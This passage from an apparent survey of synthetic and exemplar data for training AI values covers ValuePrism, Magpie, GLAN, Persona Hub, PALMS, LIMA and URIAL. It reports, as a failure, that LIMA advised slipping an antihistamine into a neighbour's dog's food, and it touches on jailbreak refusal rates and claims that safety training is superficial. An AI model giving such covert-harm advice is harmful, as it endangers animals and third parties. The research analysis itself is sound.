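Generating the data cost $1,044. Having people check a tenth of it cost $4,680, so checking all of it at the same rate would have cost about 45 times as much as generating it. Three crowdworkers looked at each item in the sample. All three rated the item good in 91% of cases and accepted the label in 87%. They suggested a missing consideration only 0.35% of the time.

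A second survey, which asked whether people personally agreed with the items, gave a less favourable result. More than 600 Americans, recruited to include many people from marginalised groups, reviewed 683 items from 100 situations and agreed 81% of the time. They also reported a missing perspective 30% of the time, though many wrote only "yes" without naming one. People can accept a consideration as reasonable and still disagree with it, so a developer who asks only about quality will learn little about whose values the data reflect.

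After correcting for the number of tests, Sorensen and colleagues found no significant differences between demographic groups. A few individual items still divided people. When asked about sheltering a fugitive in Pennsylvania in 1851, 16 of 17 liberals but 7 of 17 conservatives agreed that a duty to protect life applied. The researchers picked this out as one of the widest gaps, and the groups are small, so it is weak evidence about the dataset as a whole.

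ValuePrism has no overall verdicts, so anyone who wants one must find a way to weigh the considerations. Sorensen and colleagues trained a student model, Kaleido, on the data and calculated a verdict on an act *a* by adding up the considerations *v* that it generated:

$$\text{verdict}(a) = \sum_{v} R(v \mid a) \times V(v \mid a)$$

Here *V* measures how far a consideration supports or opposes the act, and *R*, the weight, measures how relevant it is. Kaleido learned relevance by distinguishing the considerations GPT-4 had listed for a situation from those it had listed for other situations. No person set the weights, so a high weight means roughly that GPT-4 would have been likely to mention the consideration. The relevance scores correlated only weakly, at 0.25 to 0.31, with the share of people who thought a consideration relevant.

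On four collections of human moral judgments, this method gave the right answer between 48% and 78% of the time. Delphi, which was trained on human judgments, scored between 78% and 87%. Part of the gap came from poor calibration, and simple corrections raised the lowest score from 48% to 63%. Still, a list of considerations is not enough to recover people's verdicts.

The list could help a developer choose which situations to request those verdicts for. When Kaleido's considerations conflicted, people were more likely to find the situation ambiguous or controversial, although the researchers had not trained the model to predict this. An author with time for only a hundred verdicts could start with these situations.

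### Prompts and topic lists without verdicts

In other projects, people write the situations or topics but leave the judgment to a separate set of principles. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to adopt 11 personas, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and one devoted to the flourishing of humanity. For each persona, they wrote about ten first-person statements of character and several prompts to bring out each statement, so presumably a few dozen prompts per persona. Llama 3.3 70B then expanded the prompts into a longer and more varied list.

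The prompts had no answers. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, wrote the preferred answers with the persona's statements in its system prompt, and the student wrote the rejected answers without those statements. After training on these pairs, each student generated 12,000 more transcripts in which it reflected on its own character or talked to a copy of itself. It then trained on those transcripts too.

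One published example shows how much the statements can change a model's answer to the same question. A user asks whether it is normal to call the police about a neighbour's barking dog. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B listed noise rules, animal control and record-keeping. After being trained to be nonchalant, it suggested a chat through the fence, or just enjoying the "free alarm system".

Maiya and colleagues also measured which of about 150 traits each model preferred to express. The three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving persona. This suggests that a page or so of human text, once expanded, can override differences between students. The result doesn't show whose idea of "loving" the models learned, because GLM 4.5 Air wrote the preferred answers for all three. GLM 4.5 Air also judged which traits the models expressed.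 The researchers acknowledge that relying on model judges may make the evaluation circular and that human raters would strengthen it.

Anthropic's character training used even less human text at this stage. According to the company's 2024 account, quoted by Willison (2024), Claude wrote the user messages relevant to each trait. People came in later, and the process relies on researchers "closely checking how each trait changes the model's behavior", according to the same account as quoted by Lambert.

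A small amount of human writing can seed a very large amount of generated text. For *Aligners*, Ngweta, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) wrote 20 types of question, with topics and sample questions, such as what to do after seeing an interview panel discriminate against a disabled candidate. Falcon-40B, a base model, used these to generate new topics and questions. It then wrote a poor answer and a better one to each question, guided by three short principles (care, politeness and fairness) and five worked examples. The resulting dataset had over 100,000 items for ethics alone. GPT-4 and another scoring model evaluated the trained systems, because the researchers considered human evaluation too difficult and slow.

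*Alignment midtraining for animals* used human-written lists to supply only the settings for a value. A program filled a template by drawing at random from each of four lists, which contained 50 institutions, 40 subject areas, 8 document types and 7 styles of reasoning. The lists allow 112,000 combinations, of which the roughly 2,500 generated documents cover about 2% at most. They add variety, but no item on them can change the verdict. Every prompt asserted that AI systems trained to be helpful, honest and harmless naturally develop empathy for non-human beings, and the documents consistently presented concern for animals as leading to better results.

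The student model was trained on documents that never required it to learn what to do when compassion means giving something up. It still scored 77% on a 26-question test of reasoning about animal welfare, while a model trained on questions and compassionate answers scored 40%. The comparison favours the documents because they contained 5.12 million training tokens, against 0.19 million in the answers. In addition, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and graded the test, so the student might have scored well partly because it had picked up Gemini's way of talking about animals.

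## Generating instructions without seeds, and with personas

A developer can also generate training questions without writing any seeds, by drawing on other sources such as the generator's earlier training, a list of academic subjects, web pages or descriptions of imaginary users. Researchers developed most of these methods to make models more helpful. These methods matter for value data because they show what questions and answers a generator produces when the developer has written no examples of either.

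### Having the model write the user's message

Chat models receive text in a fixed format. A program joins three pieces to make the input *x*:

$$x = T_{\text{pre}} \oplus q \oplus T_{\text{post}}$$

Here *q* is the user's message, *T*<sub>pre</sub> is the marker that opens the user's turn, and *T*<sub>post</sub> closes that turn and opens the assistant's.

*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gave Llama 3 chat models only the opening part of the chat template, up to the marker that precedes a user's message. Because a user's message always follows that marker, the model continues by writing one, and it stops when it produces the marker that ends the turn. The same model then answers the message in the full template. Repeating this with random sampling gives a large and varied set of messages. Some are odd, such as one in which a user waiting for a cup of coffee to cool notices that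 it is lighter at the surface than further down, and asks whether the assistant has ever observed this.

The method relies on Meta having already trained its Llama models on conversations in this format. That training does not obviously explain why the models can write the user's half. In the fine-tuning formula given earlier, the loss covers only the response tokens, so training never directly rewards a model for predicting what a user would type. Xu and colleagues report that Magpie still produces good messages from models trained this way. They suggest that the models implicitly remember the distribution of messages they saw, but leave the idea for future research.

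If they are right, Magpie gives a rough sample of the kinds of request in Llama's training data, which Meta has kept private. More than half of the messages from the 70-billion-parameter model were requests for information. Creative writing, advice, planning and mathematics came next. This mix is only suggestive, because outsiders can't check it against the original data and a smaller Llama model sorted the messages.

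Xu and colleagues generated 3 million conversations with the 8-billion-parameter model and 1 million with the larger one. At their estimated prices, the two sets would cost about $360 and $1,100. They list the human effort as "No", which is fair for the developer running the program. But Meta trained the official 8-billion-parameter model on more than 10 million examples, and whatever people wrote or chose for that training influences the questions and answers.

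People also make some choices after the data is generated. Xu and colleagues offer six ready-made filters for the larger model's data, and five of them keep the longest answers.

### Seedless data against seeded data

Xu and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 3 8B on 300,000 filtered conversations from the larger model. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2, in which a GPT-4 model compares two answers to each of 805 instructions and picks the better one. After a correction for answer length, the trained model's answers beat GPT-4 Turbo's 25.1% of the time, compared with 22.9% for Meta's own chat version of Llama 3 8B. The trained model scored lower than Meta's version on a set of school mathematics problems, 48% against 72%, because few of the generated messages needed reasoning. Adding 150,000 generated questions on mathematics, coding and reasoning raised its score to 63%.

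They also compared Magpie with Self-Instruct, the seeded method described earlier. Llama 3 8B wrote 100,000 conversations with each method, and they trained a separate student on each set.

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2, wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Arena-Hard, wins against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie | 20.2% | 15.7% |
| Self-Instruct | 7.2% | 4.0% |

Xu and colleagues found that the Self-Instruct questions lacked variety because they mostly followed the patterns of the seeds. This is good evidence that old seeds can limit a newer generator, but weaker evidence against seeds in general, because the team followed the original Self-Instruct set-up, which was designed for a base model. Seeds written for Llama 3 might have worked much better. Both benchmarks also measure how helpful an answer seems to a GPT-4 judge, so a student model could score well on them while giving advice that the developer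 would reject.

In another experiment, Xu and colleagues kept 300,000 questions written by Llama 3 8B but had a Qwen model of similar size answer them. The student's AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 22.7% to 15.0%. They call this a slight degradation and conclude that Magpie depends little on the model that answers. That seems too generous, since the student lost a third of its wins. Two models may also give opposite advice on questions of value and both write it well, so the choice of answering model could matter a great deal there without changing the benchmark score.

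The paper reports some ethics results from a collection of tests called TrustLLM. The student refused 80% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, while Meta's chat version refused 93%. The scores on moral judgments are mixed, although Xu and colleagues describe the student as better on ethics. The student was right on 69% of one set of judgments, against 65% for Meta's version, and on 63% of another set, against 94%. The two models received different amounts and kinds of training, so the absence of seeds may have little to do with these gaps.

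### Starting from a list of subjects

Magpie leaves the choice of topics to the generator, while GLAN, a method from Microsoft, plans them in advance. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Data (Almost) from Scratch*, had GPT-4 list the fields of human knowledge and divide them into disciplines. Human annotators then voted on which disciplines to keep, leaving 126. For each discipline, GPT-4 listed 100 to 200 subjects that a student should learn. It then wrote a syllabus of 10 to 30 class sessions for each subject, with about five key concepts per session. To make a question, the program picked up to five concepts from one or two sessions, and GPT-4 wrote a homework problem about them.

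In this design, a few votes can lead to a large amount of data. Taking the middle of each range, the 126 disciplines yield about 19,000 subjects and 380,000 class sessions. Five concepts can form 31 combinations, so there are almost 12 million sets of concepts even without combining sessions. Li and colleagues generated 10 million questions with answers and trained Mistral 7B on them. Its score on school mathematics problems rose from 43.4% to 80.8%, and on a coding test from 28.0% to 48.8%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, rose only from 62.3% to 62.9%.

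GLAN resembles LAB, IBM's taxonomy method, except that LAB also uses human-written examples for every leaf of the tree. Without those examples, the developer controls the subject of a question but not the kind of question. A syllabus on ethics would probably lead to homework about Kant's view of lying rather than a message from somebody whose friend has hidden three years of income.

Li and colleagues generated the answers with GPT-3.5 because it was faster than GPT-4 and, in their judgment, good enough. Speed is a sensible reason to choose a model for homework answers, but for value data the choice would also determine which model's default judgment the student model learns.

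### Starting from web documents

Web pages describe far more situations than a developer could list. *From Real to Synthetic* presents SynthQuestions, a dataset of a million instructions generated from such pages. For each page, Llama 3 8B generates a description of a user and their reason for asking, then writes the question. For example, given a paper on genetic tests of thyroid samples, it described a medical researcher who wants to design a better diagnostic tool.

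The dataset partly relies on seeds, because its prompts contain examples drawn from 29,000 existing questions. The researchers started with 1.92 million conversations from seven collections and had a larger Llama model select the most demanding questions. They describe all seven collections as human-labelled, but Xu and colleagues describe one, UltraChat, as synthetic. The selection criteria included technical accuracy and problem-solving. A short, unhappy message from someone who doesn't know whether to keep a friend's secret would probably score badly on these criteria, so such a filter could remove the questions most needed in value data.

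A Llama 3 8B model trained on SynthQuestions scored 18.9% on AlpacaEval 2. This was the best result among the open datasets compared, but below the 22.9% scored by Meta's chat version.

In *BridgeAlign*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to the humanities and social sciences, where questions often have no single correct answer. They filtered 30 million web documents using quality criteria written by experts. For each document that passed, a Qwen model wrote an instruction that might have produced it, giving the imagined user a stance, a mindset and a tone. The model then followed its own instruction to write a second document. This produced pairs of human and generated texts on the same subject, which the researchers could use for preference training.

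Peng and colleagues first treated the human text as the better one in every pair. The student quickly learned to tell the two sources apart by superficial signs, and so learned little about quality. They then had a model score both texts against the experts' criteria and treated the higher-scoring text as better. The criteria worked well in a test where 20 annotators rated more than 400 documents, and the Qwen model's ratings agreed with the majority 86% of the time. But the human texts typically scored lower, which Peng and colleagues attribute partly to noise in the web pages and partly to the Qwen model's tendency to overrate documents it had written itself.

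In the final version, the model wrote a copy of the higher-scoring text that was slightly worse in qualities such as emotion and depth, and the student learned to prefer the original. Since the generated text usually scored higher, most of the preferred examples were presumably generated. The human documents supplied the subjects and the experts' criteria supplied a standard, but a model judged which text met it.

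The student, Qwen3-8B, trained on 210,000 of these pairs and beat the strongest of 11 competing methods by an average of 0.71 points on tasks that depend on human preference, such as writing and role-play. Peng and colleagues also trained it on other datasets, using at most 210,000 examples from each. Its average over 17 benchmarks was 60.7 without further training, 61.7 after training on stories written by people, and 62.4 after training on SynthQuestions. The last two datasets differ in subject and style as well as authorship, and none of the benchmarks measures whose values the student has learned, so the small gap between their scores is of very little use to a developer of value data.

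### A billion imaginary users

Another way to vary the questions is to vary the person asking. A persona is a short description of someone, such as "a machine learning researcher focused on neural network architectures". *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (Ge, Chan and colleagues, 2024) introduced Persona Hub, a collection of about a billion personas.

They gave a model passages of web text and asked who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike each one. This misses people who seldom appear in such text, so they also asked who has a close relationship with each persona. For example, a nurse at a children's hospital leads to a sick child, and a shelter worker leads to a beggar. They repeated this step six times. Finally, they removed personas whose wording or meaning was more than 90% similar to another's, which left 1,015,863,523.

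To use a persona, the developer simply adds it to the generation prompt, so that "create a math problem" becomes a request for a problem connected with a linguist or a cab driver. Ge and colleagues had GPT-4 write 1.09 million math problems this way and GPT-4o solve them. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model trained on most of these scored 64.9% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, while the official chat version of the model scored 49.6%. This shows that the data were useful, but the official model is a poor control for measuring how much the personas contributed. A better control would be a model trained on a million problems written without personas and solved by the same GPT-4o.

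Ge and colleagues checked variety more directly by generating problems from pairs of similar personas. When the personas had a similarity of 0.9, most pairs of problems had a similarity between 0.6 and 0.75. They concluded that the personas could keep synthetic data diverse even at a billion items. That is a large extrapolation from a test on pairs of mathematics problems, and later measurements are less encouraging.

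A persona keeps very little of the original human text. The researchers roughly estimate that Persona Hub has about 10 billion tokens, or around ten per persona, while the public web has about 100 trillion. If a web page is a shopkeeper's long defence of keeping some cash income off the books, the model might reduce it to "a small-business owner worried about taxes". The generator can use that persona to write a new question, but the shopkeeper's argument is lost.

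### Whether personas make data more varied

*Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) compared two sets of persona-based instructions, from Persona Hub and Tülu 3, with two sets written by people. One measure was the compression ratio, which shows how much a text shrinks when a program removes repetition, so lower values mean less repetition. The human sets scored 2.47 and 2.58, and the persona-based sets 2.84 and 3.20. The persona-based sets were also less diverse on the other four measures, which covered repeated phrases, grammatical patterns and similarity of meaning.

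In a second experiment, the researchers used personas to vary the answers. Two models answered each of 100 creative-writing prompts without a persona, with a detailed persona, and with a shortened version of the same persona. For example, the researchers cut "a PR manager with insights into public relations strategy and press releases for influencers" to "a PR manager". The researchers also repeated each test with a length limit based on the human answer to the same prompt.

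| Compression ratio of the answers (lower is more varied) | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 2.77 | 2.36 |
| Short persona | 2.71 | 2.30 |
| Detailed persona | 2.71 | 2.27 |
| No persona, length limit | 2.57 | 2.29 |
| Detailed persona, length limit | 2.51 | 2.20 |

Personas helped a little, but making them more detailed added almost nothing. For Llama, a length limit helped more than a persona did. The human answers scored 2.51, and Llama matched that score only when given both a persona and a length limit.

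Like ROUGE-L, these measures mostly count words and patterns, and Kambhatla and colleagues say they leave the question of diversity of meaning largely open. They also found that DeepSeek's answers under the detailed and the shortened persona were more alike when the prompt was longer (a correlation of 0.36), and they conclude that detailed instructions override the persona. A moral case with a full set of facts is a detailed prompt, so giving the generator a persona when it answers one may change very little.

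Richer personas might still be more realistic. *DeepPersona* (2025) criticises existing personas as shallow and builds longer ones. Its simulated citizens came 17% closer to real national results on a personality test than citizens simulated directly by a language model. That is a modest gain over another synthetic method, and personas with a realistic spread of personalities won't necessarily produce a realistic range of moral problems.

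### Who the imaginary users are

If nobody controls the mix, generated people tend to resemble one another in age, background and politics. The sample populations in *The Personality Trap* (2026) consisted mainly of young people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. The researchers then raised neuroticism (roughly, a tendency to anxiety) and psychoticism (hostile and impulsive behaviour) to their maximum. The share of people with progressive politics rose, particularly when psychoticism was high. So a developer who asked for more anxious users, perhaps to train a model to give reassurance, could unintentionally change those users' politics.

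*LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) used personas to simulate the 2024 US presidential election. With one type of generated persona, the Democrats won every state, although Donald Trump won the real election. The skew in simulated opinions grew as models wrote more of each persona's content. This may be compatible with the improvement in *DeepPersona*, because the two studies measured different things. Added detail could bring personality scores closer to the real averages while moving political opinions further away.

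Human data can correct part of this. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025) contains 6 million synthetic Americans, whose characteristics the company checked against US Census distributions. The census figures are somewhat like a statistical anchor and can keep the generator from making nearly everyone young. But the census doesn't collect views on questions such as whether to report a friend to the tax office, so a model still has to invent them. *Synthia* (2025) builds its personas from real social media posts instead, which preserves more of what people think. Its personas also reflect whatever distinguishes people who post a lot from people who don't.

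The effect on training data depends on where the developer uses the personas. The election study concerns opinions that a model expresses in character. If the developer uses a persona only to help write the question, its politics may never appear in the answer, but a skewed set of personas will still affect which problems come up. Young graduates will often ask about flatmates and first jobs, and seldom about whether to move a husband with dementia into a care home.

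### A new user with the same adviser

All of these methods use human text, but most of it affects the questions.

| Data | Main source of the questions | Source of the judgment in the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie | The generator's earlier training | The same generator |
| GLAN | A model's list of disciplines, which people pruned | GPT-3.5 |
| SynthQuestions | Web pages and 29,000 existing questions | A Llama 3 model |
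| BridgeAlign | Web pages and imagined users | Web authors and a Qwen model, which also ranks the texts by experts' criteria |
| Persona Hub | Personas inferred from web text | Whichever model answers |

Only BridgeAlign includes a human-written standard for what makes one answer better than another, and that standard is more about writing quality than moral judgment. In the other methods, the developer's prompts can add some guidance. With Magpie, for instance, a system prompt about mathematics makes the model write mathematical questions. A system prompt about personal dilemmas would presumably make it write questions about those, but wouldn't specify what advice the answers should give.

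In the tax case, personas could make the person asking about the friend's hidden income an accountant, a volunteer at a shelter or the friend's former wife. Suppose that without personas, 95% of the generator's answers include advice to speak to the friend first. Ten thousand personas would give ten thousand different questions, but if the personas didn't affect the advice, about 9,500 of the answers would still include it. The dataset would look varied by any measure of wording or topic while repeating one judgment, and the student would probably learn that judgment more firmly because the data applied it to so many people.

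The generator's advice may depend on who is asking. Sometimes it should, because an accountant could have professional duties that a volunteer doesn't. But nobody has specified which differences between users should change the advice. The generator might treat the former wife as vindictive and urge her to drop the matter, or be stricter with the accountant than the developer would like. Each persona therefore creates a variant of the case that no person has judged, much like the variants generated from seed cases.

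A developer could look for such effects by changing only the persona in a case and counting how often the advice changes. People would then need to read only the cases where the advice changed. This would show where the generator treats users differently, but it would miss a poor judgment that the generator applies to everyone.

Putting the persona in the answering prompt would make the judgments more varied. The generator could answer once as a retired judge and once as a young trade unionist, and the developer could train on both answers. But these would be the generator's guesses about what such people think. Kambhatla and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which models playing personas flattened social groups or caricatured them. A real retired judge might give different advice, and the developer would have to ask some judges to find out.

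## Small sets of human-written exemplar answers

An exemplar answer puts a person's judgment directly into the training data. The clearest evidence of what a model can learn from such answers comes from experiments that used them without a generator, either as the only training data or as a few examples in the prompt.

### Eighty answers on eight topics

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) of OpenAI tried to change how GPT-3 responds to sensitive questions by training it on 80 answers. They chose eight topics and wrote a short position on each, drawing on US law and international human rights law. For example, the model should oppose terrorism. It should also oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and likeability, and treat attractiveness as subjective.

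Ten of the 80 questions dealt with topics on which GPT-3 had done badly, such as "What makes a person beautiful?" The other 70 covered subjects like history, science and government policy, and one asked why San Francisco doesn't build more housing. A professional writer answered all 80 questions in 40 to 340 words each. For the ten targeted questions, the researchers supplied an outline of the answer they wanted. They checked the other answers against their own positions and changed some. In an earlier attempt, one of the researchers had written the answers herself. The trained model then matched the quality of her writing, which the researchers considered substandard, and its answers tended to be more biased.

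The writing guidelines specified an "encyclopedic" style, without the first person, anecdotes or feelings. This affects how the results should be interpreted, because a model could learn the style without learning the positions.

Solaiman and Dennison trained eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. As a control, they trained each size on 100 passages of ordinary, well-written text of similar length, taken from books and Wikipedia. Every model then answered 40 new questions, five per topic, three times each. Three people rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the written position, without knowing which model produced it.

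### What the PALMS models learned

The models trained on the 80 answers got higher ratings than the original and control models, and the improvement was greatest in the largest models. Automatic toxicity scores showed a similar pattern, and training took the largest model from the most toxic to the least toxic. Training barely affected other abilities, with 12 of 18 test scores changing by less than about one percentage point.

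The average ratings for the largest model differ a lot by topic.

| Topic | Main thrust of the position | Original model | Trained model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human characteristics | Beauty and likeability are subjective | 2.55 | 4.35 | 1.80 |
| Health | Do not diagnose or prescribe | 3.20 | 4.56 | 1.36 |
| Politics | Stay nonpartisan | 2.38 | 3.58 | 1.20 |
| Relationships | Standards depend on the people involved | 3.04 | 4.23 | 1.19 |
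| Injustice | Oppose it | 2.79 | 3.87 | 1.08 |
| Abuse and violence | Oppose it and encourage seeking help | 2.86 | 3.93 | 1.07 |
| Sexual activity | Oppose illegal or nonconsensual acts | 2.98 | 3.40 | 0.42 |
| Terrorism | Oppose it | 3.26 | 3.47 | 0.21 |

The four largest gains came on topics where the position mostly requires the model to stay neutral or avoid giving a verdict. They average 1.39 points, twice the 0.70 for topics where the model has to oppose something. A detached, encyclopedic tone would by itself produce much of the improvement on the first group. The choice of training questions might also explain the gap, since two of the five targeted questions that Solaiman and Dennison published were about beauty or likeability and none was about sex or terrorism. A lack of room for improvement doesn't explain it, because health and terrorism started at almost the same rating.

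The control's passages were not answers to questions, so some of the trained models' advantage over the control may come from having practised the right format. A better control would use 80 answers by the same writer that either take no position or take the opposite one. Solaiman and Dennison suggest the second option for future work.

One of the trained model's answers went beyond the positions. When asked whether terrorist attacks can be justified, the original 175-billion-parameter model said yes. The trained model said that no moral grounds could justify them, then added that soldiers may be justified in killing civilians for a greater good and that a police officer who kills a criminal on duty hasn't necessarily done wrong. The position on terrorism covers neither war nor policing, so the model most likely got these judgments from its pretraining.

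Solaiman and Dennison suspect that pretraining also explains the successes. 34 of the 40 test questions had no similar training question, and they think the model was extrapolating from text in its pretraining data that already expressed the desired behaviour. If so, the 80 answers worked by steering GPT-3 toward a kind of writing it had already learned. They warn that the method may work less well for cultures that appear rarely in the pretraining data.

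The training also had side effects. The researchers had each model complete phrases such as "Muslims are" 800 times and recorded the most common descriptive word. For the largest model, this word changed from "Brotherhood" to "Heterosexual", which they describe as a new bias. Smaller trained models formed new associations, including "Intelligence" for Jewish people and "Tomboy" for women, and two of these models still associated Muslims with terrorism. The most common word is a crude measure, but the results are a reason not to check only the topics that the exemplars address.

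### LIMA and the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) used a larger set of exemplars to test a general claim about what fine-tuning does. They trained a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 prompts and answers, with no preference training. They wrote 200 of these pairs themselves and took 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions. The other 750 came from online communities: 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction.

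LIMA aimed for varied questions with answers in one consistent style. It used highly rated Stack Exchange answers, leaving out any that were very short, very long or written in the first person. The answers its research team wrote often acknowledged the question before answering it. So most of the human effort went into selecting and polishing text to sound like a good assistant, and only a small part into deciding what an assistant should value.

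Crowdworkers compared LIMA's answers with those of five other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a LLaMA model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 generated examples. The test somewhat favoured LIMA because 230 of the prompts came from a second group of the paper's authors, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this group had significant contact with the authors who wrote the training examples.

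LIMA presents its results as strong support for what it calls the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that nearly all of a model's knowledge and abilities come from pretraining, and that alignment teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used" in conversations with people. On this view, a base model can already write like a textbook, a forum troll or a patient adviser, and fine-tuning teaches it which of these styles to use.

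The most important result for values comes from just 13 of the training prompts, which were toxic or malicious to some degree. Zhou and colleagues wrote answers to these that refused at least part of the request and explained why. After training, LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts. It was safe on only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent and, by subtraction, on 18 of the other 20. Zhou and colleagues report no model trained without the 13 examples, so we can't tell how much the examples contributed. And with only ten malicious test prompts, the true rate of safe answers to such prompts could plausibly be from about 30% to 80%.

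LIMA refused to give out a celebrity's address, but it was more likely to give an unsafe answer when the malicious intent was only implicit. In one prompt, a user plans to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food to stop it barking, and asks what would look natural. LIMA said it had used an antihistamine to quiet dogs before, the kind of first-person claim the researchers had filtered out of the Stack Exchange answers, and explained how to give it. The model seems to have treated the question as an ordinary request for advice and replied as a helpful forum user might.

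LIMA's 1,000 training examples contained no dialogues, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in test conversations. After the researchers added 30 dialogues to the training set, it failed on 1 of 46. A few examples seem to be enough to teach a model how to take turns, probably because every conversation needs much the same skill. Malicious requests have less in common with each other, and recognising one may require working out what the user intends to do.

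### What the hypothesis would mean for values

If alignment teaches only format, a small set of exemplars can't give a student model a moral view it couldn't already express. This isn't a severe limit, because pretraining text contains a wide range of moral views. A base model can write both the stranger's advice about the dog and a vet's refusal to help. Exemplars might teach it to write like the vet, just as they teach it to write in complete paragraphs.

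But "format" is a poor word for the difference between the stranger and the vet, since the two answers could have the same length, layout and friendly tone. The hypothesis can therefore be read narrowly, to mean that exemplars select only a manner of writing, or more broadly, to mean that they can also select an outlook. If the narrow reading is right, a developer who trains on a few good answers will get a polite model with whatever values pretraining happened to favour. If the broader reading is right, the developer can get the intended values, provided that the exemplars distinguish them from similar ones.

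LIMA's human ratings can't decide between these readings, since people may prefer an answer for its manner, its substance or both.

### Exemplars in the prompt

A base model can also learn from exemplars in its prompt, without any training. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, call their version URIAL. Its prompt is only 1,011 tokens long and contains general instructions to be helpful, honest and safe, followed by three questions with carefully written answers. One question is how best to torture a friend who stole money. The answer comforts the user, points out the ethical problems and suggests something more constructive.

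The researchers had OpenAI models score the answers to 1,000 prompts from 1 to 5. Llama 2 70B averaged 4.74 with URIAL, slightly above the 4.67 of Meta's chat version, which had gone through fine-tuning and preference training. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 4.33 with URIAL, below its chat version's 4.47.

Lin and colleagues also tested the hypothesis more directly. They took an answer from a chat model and, at each token, gave the corresponding base model the question and the answer so far. The base model ranked the chat model's actual next token first in 77.7% of positions and in the top three in 92.2%. The tokens on which the two models differed most were often words like "Thank", "However", "sorry" and "cannot", which the researchers describe as stylistic. They concluded that alignment mainly teaches a model the language style of an AI assistant.

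This conclusion doesn't follow for values. The word "cannot" may decide whether the user gets help, so it is hardly a matter of style. The method also gives the base model the chat model's earlier words. After "I'm sorry, but I cannot", almost any competent model will continue with a refusal, even if it would have helped without those words. Two models could also agree on 79 of 80 words when answering the question about the friend's hidden income, yet give opposite advice because one writes "report" where the other writes "ask".

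### One sentence in one exemplar

Lin and colleagues found that replacing their three examples with three others hardly changed Mistral 7B's average score, and concluded that URIAL is robust to the choice of examples. In *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) kept the URIAL questions but replaced the answers with ones written by GPT-4, then tested Llama 2 base models on 100 safety prompts.

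| Answers in the prompt | Safety score, 7B | Safety score, 13B | Safety score, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL's answers | 4.97 | 4.95 | 5.00 |
| GPT-4's answers | 3.50 | 3.84 | 4.92 |
| GPT-4's answers with one sentence added | 3.88 | 4.36 | 4.93 |

GPT-4's answer to the torture question sensibly advised against revenge and suggested a calm conversation with the friend or, if necessary, a mediator. But it never explicitly refused, while URIAL's answer included the sentence "However, I cannot assist with that request." With GPT-4's answers in the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter model got the lowest possible score on 32 of the 100 prompts, compared with none before.

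Huang and colleagues then inserted that one sentence into GPT-4's answer. This recovered about a quarter of the lost safety score for the smallest model and nearly half for the 13-billion-parameter model. The rest of the loss must have come from other differences, perhaps including those in the two answers unrelated to safety.

Both versions of the exemplar rejected torture, so the smaller models can't have been relying only on that shared judgment. They were much better at copying an explicit refusal than at working out from good advice that they should refuse other harmful requests, whereas the largest model did almost as well without an explicit refusal to copy.

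This affects synthetic data because a developer can use such a prompt for context distillation. Lin and colleagues note that earlier researchers had done so with 14 examples. If the 7-billion-parameter model wrote 10,000 answers to similar prompts using GPT-4's exemplars, about 3,200 would be of the worst kind. A strong modern generator would probably make far fewer mistakes on plainly harmful requests, but an exemplar's wording could still have a large effect on cases where the generator has no firm default.

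### Measuring abilities instead of preferences

Huang and colleagues later tested the hypothesis on tasks with checkable answers. They trained Llama 2 models on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on an Alpaca dataset of about 56,000 examples written by GPT-4. The results for the 70-billion-parameter models follow.

| Model | Factual questions | Following exact instructions | Using tools | Conversation (out of 10) |
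|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.2 | 30.9 | not reported | 3.46 |
| Trained on LIMA | 34.0 | 31.0 | 17.6 | 4.68 |
| Trained on Alpaca | 32.0 | 43.5 | 42.6 | 4.83 |
| Meta's chat version | 29.4 | 45.5 | 41.3 | 6.31 |
| Base model with URIAL | 34.3 | 31.1 | 46.9 | 5.34 |

The first column fits the hypothesis, because none of the methods added factual knowledge and all of them made the model worse at showing what it knew. The other columns are less favourable to small datasets. Training on LIMA hardly improved how well the model followed exact instructions, and the LIMA model was much worse than the Alpaca model at using tools. Huang and colleagues used a form of training that needed fewer computing resources than the original study's, which may have held the LIMA model back. Still, a set of exemplars can evidently produce answers that people like while leaving large gaps in the model's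 other abilities.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to isolate the superficial part of alignment, which they defined as whatever a model can gain by adapting only its final layer. This part was enough to make a base model safe and less toxic by their measures, but the result fell short of the fully aligned model on mathematics and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods. If they are right, safety training may be among the most superficial parts of alignment, at least as standard tests measure it.

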